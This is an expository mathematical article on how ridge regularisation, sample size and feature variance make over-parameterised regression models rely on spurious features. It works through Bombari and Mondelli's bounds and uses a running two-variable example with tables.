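# Spurious correlations in over-parameterised regression: the roles of regularisation and simplicity bias

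## Core features, spurious features and ridge regression

A regression model predicts a quantity, the label, from a set of inputs. Fitting the model means choosing coefficients that make its errors on a sample of past cases small. This procedure does not distinguish an input that determines the label from one that is only correlated with such an input. When a fitted model depends on the second kind of input, machine-learning researchers call this a spurious correlation.

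Boats mostly appear on water, so in a collection of photographs a blue background is correlated with the label "boat", and a model can lower its error by using the background. The background predicts the label only while boats appear on water and other objects do not. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) use this example in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* to motivate a linear model in which one can calculate how much a fitted model relies on the background. In the paper's lay summary, a network labels a swimmer in the ocean "boat" because its training images showed water only behind boats.

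The boat is the core feature, x, the part of the input that determines the label, g, up to noise. The background is the spurious feature, s. It is correlated with x but independent of g given x, so it adds no information about the label once x is known. Overall, s and g are still correlated because both are correlated with x, and a model can exploit this correlation.

### Two meanings of "spurious correlation"

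In high-dimensional statistics, "spurious correlation" usually means a correlation that arises by chance in the sample. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, simulated 60 observations of 800 or 6,400 independent variables and recorded the largest sample correlation between the first variable and any other. Every true correlation was zero. Based on the distribution of a sample correlation, the largest is typically about 0.42 with 800 variables and 0.48 with 6,400, and combinations of several variables correlate even more strongly with the first.

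In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) predicted the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method picked 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed ones. To judge whether 0.92 is impressive, they defined the maximum spurious correlation as the highest sample correlation that any combination of 25 measurements would reach with a response independent of all the measurements.

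A chance correlation shrinks as the sample grows, but the correlation between boats and water exists in the population of photographs and would remain if we added a million more pictures from the same source. An ordinary test set exposes a chance correlation, which disappears in a fresh sample. The blue background, however, is just as useful in an ordinary test set as in training, and causes errors only when the test photographs come from somewhere else. Usage varies somewhat, since *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists sampling noise alongside imbalance between groups as an origin of the machine-learning problem. Here, "spurious correlation" means a correlation in the population unless chance is mentioned.

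Causation does not settle which correlations are spurious either. Statisticians commonly call any non-causal correlation spurious, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers use this definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. A classifier that mistakes a cow on sand for a camel fails most of these tests. Bell and Wang also give an example of a non-causal correlation that is useful. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite well and will continue to do so. A blue background is a risky predictor of boats because that correlation can stop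 holding.

### Two variables with correlation 0.8

The smallest example that shows the problem has one core and one spurious input. Let x and s both have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ = 0.8, and let

g = x + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.25 and is independent of x and s. The correct coefficients are 1 on x and 0 on s.

A covariance matrix lists the variances of the inputs on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Here both variances are 1 and the covariance is ρ = 0.8. On a scatter plot of s against x, the points form an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. The long axis is the direction in which x and s rise together, and the short axis is the direction in which one rises as the other falls. These axes are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue, which is 1 + ρ = 1.8 for the long axis and 1 − ρ = 0.2 for the short one. Bandeira,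 Singer and Strohmer (2026) explain in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the leading eigenvectors are the directions that preserve the most variance, and that an eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is that direction's share. The long axis therefore holds 1.8/2, or 90 per cent, of the variance.

The remaining 10 per cent matters because x and s differ only along the short axis. A model can learn that x rather than s drives the label only from these differences, which are small when the correlation is 0.8.

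In high dimension, the example consists of d such pairs, independent of one another. The core feature x and the spurious feature s are then vectors of d inputs each, and the label is a weighted sum of the core inputs plus the same noise. The vector of true weights β has Euclidean norm 1, so the label still has variance 1.25. The covariance matrix of the inputs has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, each repeated d times. Bombari and Mondelli's linear model also has true coefficients of norm 1 on x and zeros on s, but it allows a much wider range of covariances.

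### Least squares, ridge and the minimum-norm interpolator

Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix Z with p columns, and the n labels as a column G. Least squares chooses the coefficients w that minimise the sum of squared errors, and the solution is

w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀG.

This requires ZᵀZ to have an inverse. With more columns than rows it has none. With two nearly identical columns it has one, but the inverse magnifies the noise in the labels. Ridge regression repairs both faults by adding a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. It minimises

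(1/n)‖G − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

with the solution

w = (ZᵀZ + nλI)⁻¹ZᵀG,

where I is the identity matrix and λ the ridge penalty. Conventions differ over the factor n. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, adds λ itself to ZᵀZ, so a penalty there is n times the one here.

Along an eigenvector of the input covariance matrix with variance v, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by v/(v + λ), so it shrinks coefficients more in directions with less variance. With unlimited data and λ = 0.2, the two-variable example keeps 90 per cent of the coefficient along the long axis and 50 per cent along the short one. Hastie notes that, for the original inputs, ridge gives identical inputs identical coefficients and draws the coefficients of correlated inputs towards each other. Since the right coefficient is 1 for x and 0 for s, drawing them together gives s some weight.

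When p is larger than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors usually fit the training data exactly, noise included. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, cover it and ridge with one formula, which in the present notation reads

w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + nλI)⁻¹G.

A positive λ gives ridge. Setting λ = 0 gives the minimum-norm interpolator, provided the rows of Z are linearly independent.

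This interpolator matters because common training methods produce it by default. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to it. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to w, so w never leaves their span. Exactly one interpolating solution lies in that span, and it is the shortest one, because any other adds a component at right angles to the data, which lengthens w without changing the fit.

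### Many inputs or many random features

A model is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training samples. Linear regression has one coefficient per input, so it is over-parameterised when there are more inputs than samples. The example with d pairs has 2d coefficients and becomes over-parameterised once 2d exceeds n. A linear model of the gene-expression data is heavily over-parameterised, with 47,292 inputs and only 90 people.

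The alternative is to keep the inputs and widen the model. A random-features model multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers, applies a non-linear function such as tanh to each entry of the result, and fits a linear regression to what comes out. It amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer whose first layer stays at its random starting values. The number of trainable coefficients equals the number of random features, which the modeller can raise at will. For a task of telling waterbirds from landbirds, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied that number from 1 to 10,000. In a second experiment they widened an ordinary image network instead. (They use "overparameterization" for growth well beyond the size at which training error reaches zero, a slightly different line from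 counting parameters against samples.)

Results about adding inputs need not carry over to adding random features. A new input can bring new information about the label, or it can be another spurious feature that happens to correlate with it. A new random feature is computed from x and s, so it adds no new information and only gives the regression another way to combine them.

When there are many inputs, the sample covariance no longer resembles the true one. Bandeira and colleagues simulate 500 independent inputs, each with variance 1, and 1,000 samples. Every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues should in theory spread from about 0.09 to 2.9. Ridge shrinks according to the sample variances, so in high dimension, calculating the shrinkage from λ and the true variances 1.8 and 0.2 can give the wrong answer. The calculation instead uses an effective penalty τ, which depends on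 λ, the sample size and the covariance.

### Why a changed correlation is a covariate shift

Patil and colleagues distinguish two ways test data can differ from training data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the distribution of the label given the inputs does not. Under regression shift, the relationship between the inputs and the label changes, while the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

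Suppose the correlation between x and s falls from 0.8 to 0 at test time. One can always split the joint distribution of the data into two factors:

P(x, s, g) = P(x, s) · P(g | x, s).

The label depends only on x, so the last factor equals P(g | x) and does not involve ρ. The new correlation changes only P(x, s), which makes it a covariate shift. The best linear rule still has coefficients of 1 on x and 0 on s, whether the correlation is 0.8, 0 or −0.8, so the change would not affect a model with those coefficients.

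In this setting, the fitted model already departs from the best rule before the shift, whether because of the penalty or the limited sample. The shift reveals this error rather than creating it. This argument requires x to be among the inputs and measured without error. If a model receives only s, the best coefficient on s is ρ, so a new correlation changes the best rule.

### Measuring reliance on the spurious feature

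Bombari and Mondelli measure the dependence on s with a swap. Take a case with core feature x, spurious feature s and label g. Replace x by an independent draw x̃ from the same population, keep s, and run the model f on the hybrid: a truck, say, on the boat's blue water. Spurious reliance is the covariance between the output and the original label,

C = Cov( f(x̃, s), g ).

The new core feature is independent of the old label, so any covariance must come from s. For a linear model in the two-variable example, C is 0.8 times the weight on s.

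They also connect C to the error on the hybrids. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's outputs on the hybrids and the true labels both have mean 0 and variance 1. Then the expected squared error, measured against the label that belongs to x̃, is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²).

This is because the old and new labels are independent, so the squares of the output's correlations with them cannot sum to more than 1. The more closely the output follows the old label, the less closely it can follow the new one. With C = 0.6, the error is at least 0.4.

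C has three limitations. Because it is a covariance, it shrinks with the output, and a model that always outputs 0 has a perfect C of 0. With d pairs, C measures only the component of the weights on s along β, so weight on spurious inputs in other directions does not affect it. In a non-linear model, s might change how the output responds to x̃ but still average out to C = 0, as when the output is the product of x̃ and s.

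For classification the usual measure is worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues form groups by combining the label with the spurious attribute. In the bird data these are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. The measure is the highest error rate in any of them:

worst-group error = max over groups of P(wrong prediction | group).

Thresholding g and s at zero would turn the running example into such a problem. Their signs would agree in about 75 per cent of cases, and the other 25 per cent would form the two minority groups.

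Computing the measure requires test data with a group label on every case, and Ye and colleagues point out that many methods for lowering it also assume such labels in training. A high value does not prove that the spurious attribute caused the errors. A model that errs on 30 per cent of every group gets the same score as one that errs on 30 per cent of the waterbirds on land and on hardly any other cases. Groups in real data can also differ in other respects, such as the share of wrong labels, which is one reason Sagawa and colleagues also built synthetic data in which only the attributes differ.

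Shifted test loss is the expected squared error on data with a different correlation ρ′ between x and s. In the two-variable example, a model with weight a on x and b on s has the loss

0.25 + (1 − a)² + b² − 2(1 − a)bρ′.

The 0.25 is the label noise, which no model can remove. The table applies the formula and C to five sets of weights. Ridge regression with λ = 0.2 and unlimited data gives the third set, and the fourth is the best rule that uses s alone.

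| Weight on x | Weight on s | C | Loss at ρ′ = 0.8 | Loss at ρ′ = 0 | Loss at ρ′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 3.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The loss distinguishes the useless model in the last row from the perfect one in the first, whereas C does not. But the loss combines two faults that C separates. At ρ′ = 0, the ridge model's loss is 0.13 above the noise level, with 0.09 from too little weight on x and 0.04 from the weight on s. The ranking of models by loss also depends on the test correlation. With a weight of 0.7 on x, adding a weight of 0.2 on s lowers the loss at the training correlation but raises it at zero. The two models have equal loss at a correlation of one third.

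## Ridge regression with one core and one spurious block of inputs

The sample in the last table was unlimited, so the weight of 0.2 that ridge regression put on s came entirely from its penalty. With a finite sample, noise in the labels also puts weight on s. Bombari and Mondelli separate these two sources in a linear model with many inputs and calculate how much reliance on s the penalty creates.

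As in the running example, the d core inputs have true coefficients β and the d spurious inputs have true coefficients of zero, so the full coefficient vector is θ = (β, 0). The label noise has variance σ². The input covariance matrix Σ has four blocks: Σ_xx for the core inputs, Σ_ss for the spurious inputs, and Σ_xs and its transpose Σ_sx for the covariances between the two groups.

The high-dimensional result also requires Gaussian inputs with mean 0, a sample size n that grows in proportion to d, and eigenvalues of Σ that stay between two fixed positive numbers as d grows. The lower limit means that no combination of spurious inputs may duplicate a combination of core inputs. The upper limit excludes, for example, a colour that shifts every pixel of an image, because the variance along that direction grows with the number of pixels. The running example satisfies both limits because its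 eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2 for every d.

If a linear model has weights w_x on the core inputs and w_s on the spurious ones, the swap from the previous section gives

C = w_sᵀΣ_sxβ.

### Without a penalty, reliance is zero on average

Suppose that ZᵀZ has an inverse and that λ = 0. Substituting the true rule for the labels into the least-squares solution gives

w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ(Zθ + ε)
 = θ + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε,

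where ε is the column of label noise. The last term averages to zero over the noise, which leaves θ, with its zeros on s. Since C is linear in the weights, its average is zero too.

This holds unless x and s are perfectly correlated. Least squares sets the weight on s using only the part of s that x does not predict in the sample, and the label has no systematic relation to that part. At a correlation of 0.99 that part is small, so the estimated weight is noisy but still centred on zero.

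In a single fit, however, C is not exactly zero. In the running example with n = 4d (two samples per input), its standard deviation is about √(0.22/d), or 0.047 with 100 pairs and 0.015 with 1,000. The weights on s are much larger than these values suggest. Their expected squared length is about 0.35, compared with 1 for β, but most of this weight lies in directions unrelated to β, which C does not measure.

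Chance weights of this kind are largest in directions with little variance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that if a direction has standard deviation σ_v and no true covariance with the target, the least-squares weight on it is typically about σ_g/(σ_v√n), where σ_g is the standard deviation of the target. In the running example, the standard deviation along the short axis is a third of that along the long axis, so the chance error is three times as large along the short axis. An error in this direction raises the weight on x and lowers the weight on s, or the reverse.

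Emneby and colleagues studied probes, which are regressions from a neural network's internal activations to some quantity the network may represent. They predicted people's birth years from 4,096 activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. To test whether the network used the direction the probe found, they replaced one person's activation along that direction with another person's and measured the squared error between the network's new predicted decade and the second person's decade. With the least-squares direction the error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A ridge penalty equivalent to λ = 1.25 in the notation used here reduced the error to 7.1, although the ridge probe fitted the birth years less closely.

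Sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in a small transformer for which every possible input up to a fixed length was enumerated. Still, the theory and the experiment give a good reason to use a penalty, because it suppresses weights that noise has inflated. However, it also shrinks the correct weights, and does so unevenly.

### What the penalty adds

For a positive penalty, the central theorem of Bombari and Mondelli replaces the random coefficients with a fixed vector,

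w_τ = (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ.

These are the coefficients ridge would produce with unlimited data and a penalty of τ. Inserting their spurious part into the formula for C gives C_τ, and the C of an actual fit is close to C_τ with high probability.

The effective penalty τ solves

λ = τ · (1 − (1/n) tr[Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹]).

The trace, written tr, is the sum of v/(v + τ) over all eigenvalues v of Σ. Each term is the fraction of a coefficient that survives the shrinkage, so the sum acts as a count of the coefficients still in use. When that count is small compared with n, the bracket is close to 1 and τ is close to λ. In the running example with n = 4d and λ = 0.125, the count is about 1.41d, or 35 per cent of the sample size, and τ is 0.125/0.65, or about 0.19. A finite sample therefore makes the same λ shrink the coefficients harder. (With fewer samples than inputs, τ is positive even at λ = 0, which is why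 interpolating models need separate treatment.)

The guarantee has the form

P(|C − C_τ| ≥ t) ≤ K·d·exp(−d·t⁴/K)

for any t up to 1/2. The constant K depends on the noise level, the ratio of samples to inputs and the limits on the eigenvalues, but not on d. For a fixed tolerance t, the probability of a larger deviation falls almost exponentially in the number of inputs. The fourth power makes the bound very loose at practical sizes, though. With t = 0.1 the exponent is −d/(10,000K), so d has to be well above 10,000K before the bound says anything. The unpenalised fit above already had a standard deviation below 0.05 with 100 pairs. The theorem is best read as a proof that the fixed formula is right in the limit, and simulations are a better guide to how soon it becomes accurate.

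The proof relies on a result by Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*. They show that ridge coefficients in high dimension behave like the solution of a much simpler problem, the Gaussian sequence model. In that problem there is no design matrix, only one noisy observation of the true coefficients,

y = Σ^{1/2}θ + √(L/n)·h,

where the entries of h are independent standard normal variables and L is the expected squared error of the fitted model on new data from the training distribution. L includes the label noise and the model's own estimation error, so the noise in the simple problem is larger than the label noise alone would make it. Ridge regression on y with penalty τ gives

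(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ + √(L/n)·(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ^{1/2}h.

The theorem covers any function of the coefficients that never changes by more than the coefficients do. With high probability, such a function's value in the real regression is close to its average in the sequence model. C is linear in the coefficients, so it meets this condition after division by a suitable constant. The first term above is w_τ, and the second averages to zero.

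When samples outnumber inputs, Han and Xu require λ to stay above some fixed positive number, so the case λ = 0 relies on the two-line argument instead. They also extend the result beyond Gaussian inputs to linear mixtures of independent, light-tailed variables, but with a weaker probability bound and only for most true coefficient vectors, as measured by volume. Vectors with zeros in half their entries form a set of zero volume, so the extension does not automatically cover a model with a spurious block.

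### The rise and fall of C in the running example

In the running example the pairs do not interact, so it is enough to work with the two-by-two matrix that has 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. Multiplying out w_τ gives

weight on x = 1 − τ(1 + τ)/((1 + τ)² − ρ²),
weight on s = τρ/((1 + τ)² − ρ²).

With d pairs, these are the expected weights along β in each block. C is ρ times the second,

C = τρ²/((1 + τ)² − ρ²).

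This is 0 at τ = 0 and tends to 0 as τ grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + τ)² − ρ² = 2τ(1 + τ), which simplifies to τ² = 1 − ρ², so the peak is at τ = √(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.8, the peak is at τ = 0.6, where the weights are 0.5 on x and 0.25 on s, and C = 0.2.

The weight on s rises because ridge shrinks the coefficient more along the short axis of the ellipse than along the long one. It keeps a fraction 1.8/(1.8 + τ) of the coefficient along the long axis and 0.2/(0.2 + τ) along the short one. The weight on x is half the sum of these fractions, and the weight on s is half their difference. At τ = 0.05, the coefficient has shrunk by 3 per cent along the long axis and 20 per cent along the short one, so s has a weight of about 0.09. The difference is largest at τ = 0.6, where the fractions are 0.75 and 0.25.

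The penalty on the coefficients leads to the same result. A weight of 1 on x alone has a squared norm of 1, while weights of 0.8 on x and 0.2 on s have a squared norm of only 0.68. Because s mostly follows x, the predictions hardly change. A squared penalty barely increases when a new input gets a small weight, so shrinkage moves weight from x to s.

Beyond the peak, both fractions are falling towards zero and the difference between them closes. All the weights are shrinking, including the one on s. This decline in C does not mean that the model has become better at telling x from s. The ratio of the weight on s to the weight on x is

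ρτ/(1 + τ − ρ²),

which keeps growing with τ. It is 0.5 at the peak and 0.68 at τ = 2, and it approaches 0.8 for very large penalties. A heavily penalised model depends on s more in proportion, but its outputs are so small that the covariance with the label is small too.

The height of the peak depends only on the correlation ρ and equals (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/2, which is 0.07 for ρ = 0.5, 0.2 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.43 for ρ = 0.99. It approaches one half as ρ approaches 1, because ridge splits the weight evenly between identical inputs.

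### The part of s that x leaves unexplained

The quantity 1 − ρ² in these formulas has a direct meaning. The best linear prediction of s from x is ρx, and the error of that prediction has variance 1 − ρ² = 0.36. For blocks of inputs, the corresponding quantity is the Schur complement,

S = Σ_ss − Σ_sxΣ_xx⁻¹Σ_xs.

The first term is the covariance of the spurious inputs, and the second is the part of it that x accounts for. Their difference, S, is the covariance of s that remains once x is known. The smallest eigenvalue of S, κ, is the remaining variance in the direction of s that x predicts best. If κ were zero, some combination of spurious inputs would be an exact linear function of the core inputs, and no amount of data would let us distinguish the two.

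Bombari and Mondelli use the Schur complement to express how strongly s is correlated with x, and bound C in terms of it. The mechanism is easiest to see when the core inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as in the running example. Write u = Σ_sxβ for the covariances between the spurious inputs and the label. Then C_τ has the exact form

C_τ = uᵀ[S/τ + Σ_ss + (1 + τ)I]⁻¹u.

Every term in the square brackets reduces C. With a small penalty, S/τ is by far the largest, which gives the bound

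C_τ ≤ τ‖u‖²/κ.

Reliance thus grows at most in proportion to the effective penalty, and the more of s is left unexplained by x, the slower it grows. With a large penalty the last term takes over, and

C_τ ≤ ‖u‖²/(1 + τ),

so reliance has to vanish as the penalty grows. The middle term, Σ_ss, brings in the variance of the spurious inputs, which has an effect of its own and is the basis of a third bound.

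The first bound explains why the same penalty can be harmless at one correlation and damaging at another, so a modeller cannot judge the harm from λ alone. With unlimited data and λ = 0.01, C is about 0.017 in the running example. If the correlation were 0.99, the unexplained variance would fall from 0.36 to 0.02, and the same penalty would give C = 0.245.

In the formula's bracket, only S/τ and τI change with the penalty. As τ increases, S/τ shrinks at the rate S/τ² and τI grows at the rate I, so the bracket shrinks in every direction as long as τ² is below κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement S. C therefore rises at least until τ² reaches κ, a step that Bombari and Mondelli use in their proof of the trade-off described below. In the running example, all the eigenvalues of S equal 0.36 and C peaks exactly at τ² = 0.36. When the eigenvalues differ, C may keep rising after τ²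 passes κ.

### The penalty that predicts best

Nobody chooses a penalty in order to rely on spurious features. The usual aim is a low error on new data from the training distribution, so what matters in practice is the value of C at the penalty that achieves this. The sequence model gives the error as well:

L = (σ² + τ²θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻²θ) / (1 − (1/n) tr[Σ²(Σ + τI)⁻²]).

The numerator is the label noise plus the error that shrinkage causes. The denominator is less than 1, so dividing by it inflates the total to account for random error in the coefficients. A larger penalty raises the shrinkage error but lowers the inflation. When the penalty is near zero, the drop in inflation is the larger effect, so some positive penalty always improves on plain least squares.

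The table gives the expected weights along β, together with C and L, for the running example with n = 4d and a large number of pairs.

| Ridge penalty λ | Effective penalty τ | Weight on x | Weight on s | C | In-distribution loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.028 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
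| 1.72 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The loss is lowest at λ = 0.125. Compared with no penalty, the loss falls from 0.50 to about 0.39, while C rises from 0 to about 0.16. C is still increasing with λ at that point, so a modeller who wanted less reliance on s would have to use a smaller penalty and accept a higher loss. Reducing λ to 0.028 more than halves C and raises the loss by only about 0.04. The loss at λ = 0.028 is also slightly lower than at λ = 0.45, and C is about a third as large.

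Bombari and Mondelli prove a general version of this pattern. Under certain conditions, the λ that minimises the in-distribution loss lies in an interval where C is increasing. Besides the assumptions on the data already described, their proof uses a sufficient condition under which samples far outnumber inputs. With many samples, the random error in the coefficients is small and a penalty has little to correct, so the best λ is close to zero. The point at which C stops rising does not move towards zero, because it depends on the population Schur complement. With enough data, the best λ therefore falls below that point, where C is still rising. The amount of data needed depends on the noise and the covariance.

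With only two samples per input, the running example does not meet this condition, but it still shows the pattern. Because β has equal squared length along the long and short axes, the best penalty is the noise variance times the number of inputs divided by the number of samples, or 0.25 · 2d/n. This is below the penalty at which C peaks as long as n is larger than the exact boundary for this example, which is about 1.83d.

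With enough label noise, the best λ can stop being on the rising side of C. When n = 4d, C peaks at λ = 0.45, and the best λ reaches that value when the noise variance is 0.9. If the labels are noisier still, the best λ lies beyond the peak, where a slightly larger λ lowers C. C is still positive there and therefore higher than without a penalty.

The condition on the sample size also limits the theorem's practical relevance. With fifty samples per input, the best penalty in the example, λ = 0.005, gives C = 0.009 and lowers the loss by less than 0.0001. So when samples far outnumber inputs, the trade-off exists but is almost too small to notice, at least at this correlation. The sizeable effect at two samples per input comes from evaluating the formulas directly.

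Ordinary tuning leads to this penalty. Cross-validation chooses λ by its error on held-out parts of the training data, and Han and Xu prove that, for most true coefficient vectors, it comes close to the lowest achievable prediction error. They also show that the same λ nearly minimises the error in the coefficients. Their formula for this λ gives 0.125 in the running example, where the expected squared distance between the estimated coefficients and θ falls from 0.69 without a penalty to 0.29 with it.

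This improvement is compatible with the rise in C because the two measure different things. The best penalty reduces the expected squared length of the weights on s from 0.35 to 0.12. Without a penalty, these weights are large and point in random directions. With the best penalty, a consistent part of them, about 0.2 in length, points along β and so follows the label. The penalty therefore replaces a large random error with a smaller systematic one, which is a clear gain on data with the training correlation. If the correlation changes, whether this is still a gain depends on the new correlation.

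Bombari and Mondelli also plot C and the test loss against λ in experiments, first on Gaussian data that satisfy the assumptions and then on Color-MNIST, handwritten digits whose added colour correlates with the digit. In both, C is still rising at the λ that minimises the test loss. The Gaussian experiments check the formulas at finite size. The digits are a harder test, because pixel values are far from Gaussian and no linear rule connects them exactly to the label. The agreement there suggests that the trade-off does not depend on the finer assumptions of the theorem, although a single colour applied to a whole image is an unusually easy spurious feature to learn.

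## Why high-variance spurious features are used more

A colour applied to a whole digit is easy for a linear model to learn because many pixels carry it. Suppose 100 pixels always share one value, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across the images. A model can reproduce that value with a weight of 1 on a single pixel, or with a weight of 0.01 on each of the 100. The squared weights sum to 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The ridge penalty is therefore a hundred times smaller for using the shared colour than for using a feature that appears in only one pixel. In the covariance matrix, the direction in which all 100 pixels vary together has an eigenvalue of 100.

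Bombari and Mondelli call a spurious feature simple when its covariance matrix Σ_ss has a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest. A blue background is simple in this sense because its pixels vary together from one picture to the next. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training method to use easily learned features first or most. In a linear model, these are the features with high variance.

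### Changing the variance of s

In the running example so far, x and s both had variance 1. Now let s have variance v and keep its correlation with x at ρ = 0.8. The same calculation as before gives

C = τρ²v / ((1 + τ)(v + τ) − ρ²v).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by τv isolates the effect of v:

C = ρ² / [(1 − ρ²)/τ + 1 + (1 + τ)/v].

Only the last term in the bracket contains v, and it shrinks as v grows, so C rises. The table shows the result at τ = 0.6.

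| Variance of s | Weight on x | Weight on s | Weight on s × its standard deviation | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The correlation is the same in all three rows, so s is equally informative about the label in each. A raw coefficient can be misleading because the weight on s is the same at variances 0.25 and 4, but it moves the output four times as much at variance 4 as at 0.25.

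As v grows without limit, C approaches a ceiling of 0.4 at this penalty, because the penalty for using s falls to zero while the penalty for using x stays the same. Variance affects C by changing how heavily each direction is penalised, so it matters little when τ is tiny. At τ = 0.01, C lies between 0.016 and 0.017 for all three variances, since the term (1 − ρ²)/τ dominates the bracket.

Higher variance also moves the peak of C to a larger τ. C is largest at τ = √(v(1 − ρ²)), which is 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 for the three rows. As the penalty grows, reliance on a high-variance s therefore keeps rising after reliance on a low-variance s has started to fall.

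### The third bound and the boats and trucks

Bombari and Mondelli give a general bound that involves the variance of the spurious inputs. Let M be the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ss, m the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_xx, and κ, as before, the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement S. Then

|C_τ| ≤ τ · √(Var(g) − σ²) · (M − κ) / (κ√m).

The term √(Var(g) − σ²) is the standard deviation of the label without its noise. Both it and m equal 1 in the running example. The remaining fraction compares the variance in s that x explains with the variance it leaves unexplained. Σ_ss is the sum of the explained part and the unexplained part, S, so in any direction of s, x explains a variance of at most M − κ and leaves at least κ unexplained. The bound is the penalty times the largest ratio of explained to unexplained variance that these limits allow.

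Bombari and Mondelli's reading of the bound, that C grows with M and hence with simplicity, holds only if κ stays fixed. In the running example, M is v and κ is 0.36v, so the fraction is 1.78 for every v and the bound is the same in every row of the table. M can rise while κ stays fixed only if x explains all the added variance, and then the correlation rises too. With v = 4 and an unexplained variance of 0.36, the correlation is 0.95 and C at τ = 0.6 is 0.59, compared with 0.32 when the correlation stays at 0.8.

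In a simulation on Gaussian data with 400 core inputs, 400 spurious inputs and 2,000 samples, C rose as M increased with S held at 0.5 times the identity. But part of this rise comes from the correlation between x and s in the direction that matters for the label, which also increases with M. That correlation is √(1 − 0.5/M), which is 0.87 at M = 2 and would be 0.94 at M = 4.

They also tested the idea on photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They treated the central 22-by-22-pixel square as the core feature and the rest of the image as the background. To make the background harder to learn, they added random noise of increasing variance to the outer pixels, clipped the results to the valid range, and trained on 10,000 images with λ = 1. They measured simplicity as M divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues of Σ_ss, which removes the effect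 of the background signal's overall size. To compute C, they shuffled the central squares across the backgrounds.

Adding more noise lowered both this share and C, and raised the loss on ordinary test images. A random-features model with 20,000 features showed the same trends, and the loss on the shuffled images rose and fell with C.

Bombari and Mondelli call this procedure whitening, but whitening normally means an invertible linear transformation of the inputs, whereas adding noise destroys information. In the running example, adding independent noise of variance 1 to s doubles its variance but lowers C at τ = 0.6 from 0.20 to 0.11, because the correlation between s and x falls to 0.57. The experiment shows that the model relies less on a degraded background, but it does not separate the effect of flatter eigenvalues from that of a weaker correlation. The calculation with ρ held fixed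 is therefore cleaner evidence that variance plays a role.

### Gradient descent fits high-variance directions first

A modeller who drops the penalty but stops training early gets much the same preference. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started from zero. In this limit, time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Along an eigenvector of the sample covariance with eigenvalue ℓ, training up to time t recovers the fraction

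1 − exp(−ℓt)

of the least-squares coefficient. This fraction rises with ℓ, as the ridge fraction ℓ/(ℓ + λ) does. No single choice of t makes the two equal in every direction, but t = 1/λ brings them close.

Ali and colleagues proved that early stopping at t = 1/λ gives an expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any inputs and any true coefficients. The same bound holds for prediction error on new data when averaged over true coefficient vectors pointing in all directions. When both methods use their best settings, the averaged errors of early stopping are between 1 and 1.22 times those of ridge.

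These guarantees concern total error, and C can differ by more than they might suggest. With unlimited data and both variances equal to 1, the weight on s at time t is half the difference between the two fractions,

(exp(−0.2t) − exp(−1.8t))/2.

At t = 1/0.6, training has recovered 95 per cent of the coefficient along the long axis and 28 per cent along the short one. C is therefore 0.27, compared with 0.20 for ridge with a penalty of 0.6. Stopping at the same t gives a C of 0.11 for v = 0.25 and 0.35 for v = 4, so C rises with the variance of s, as it does with ridge.

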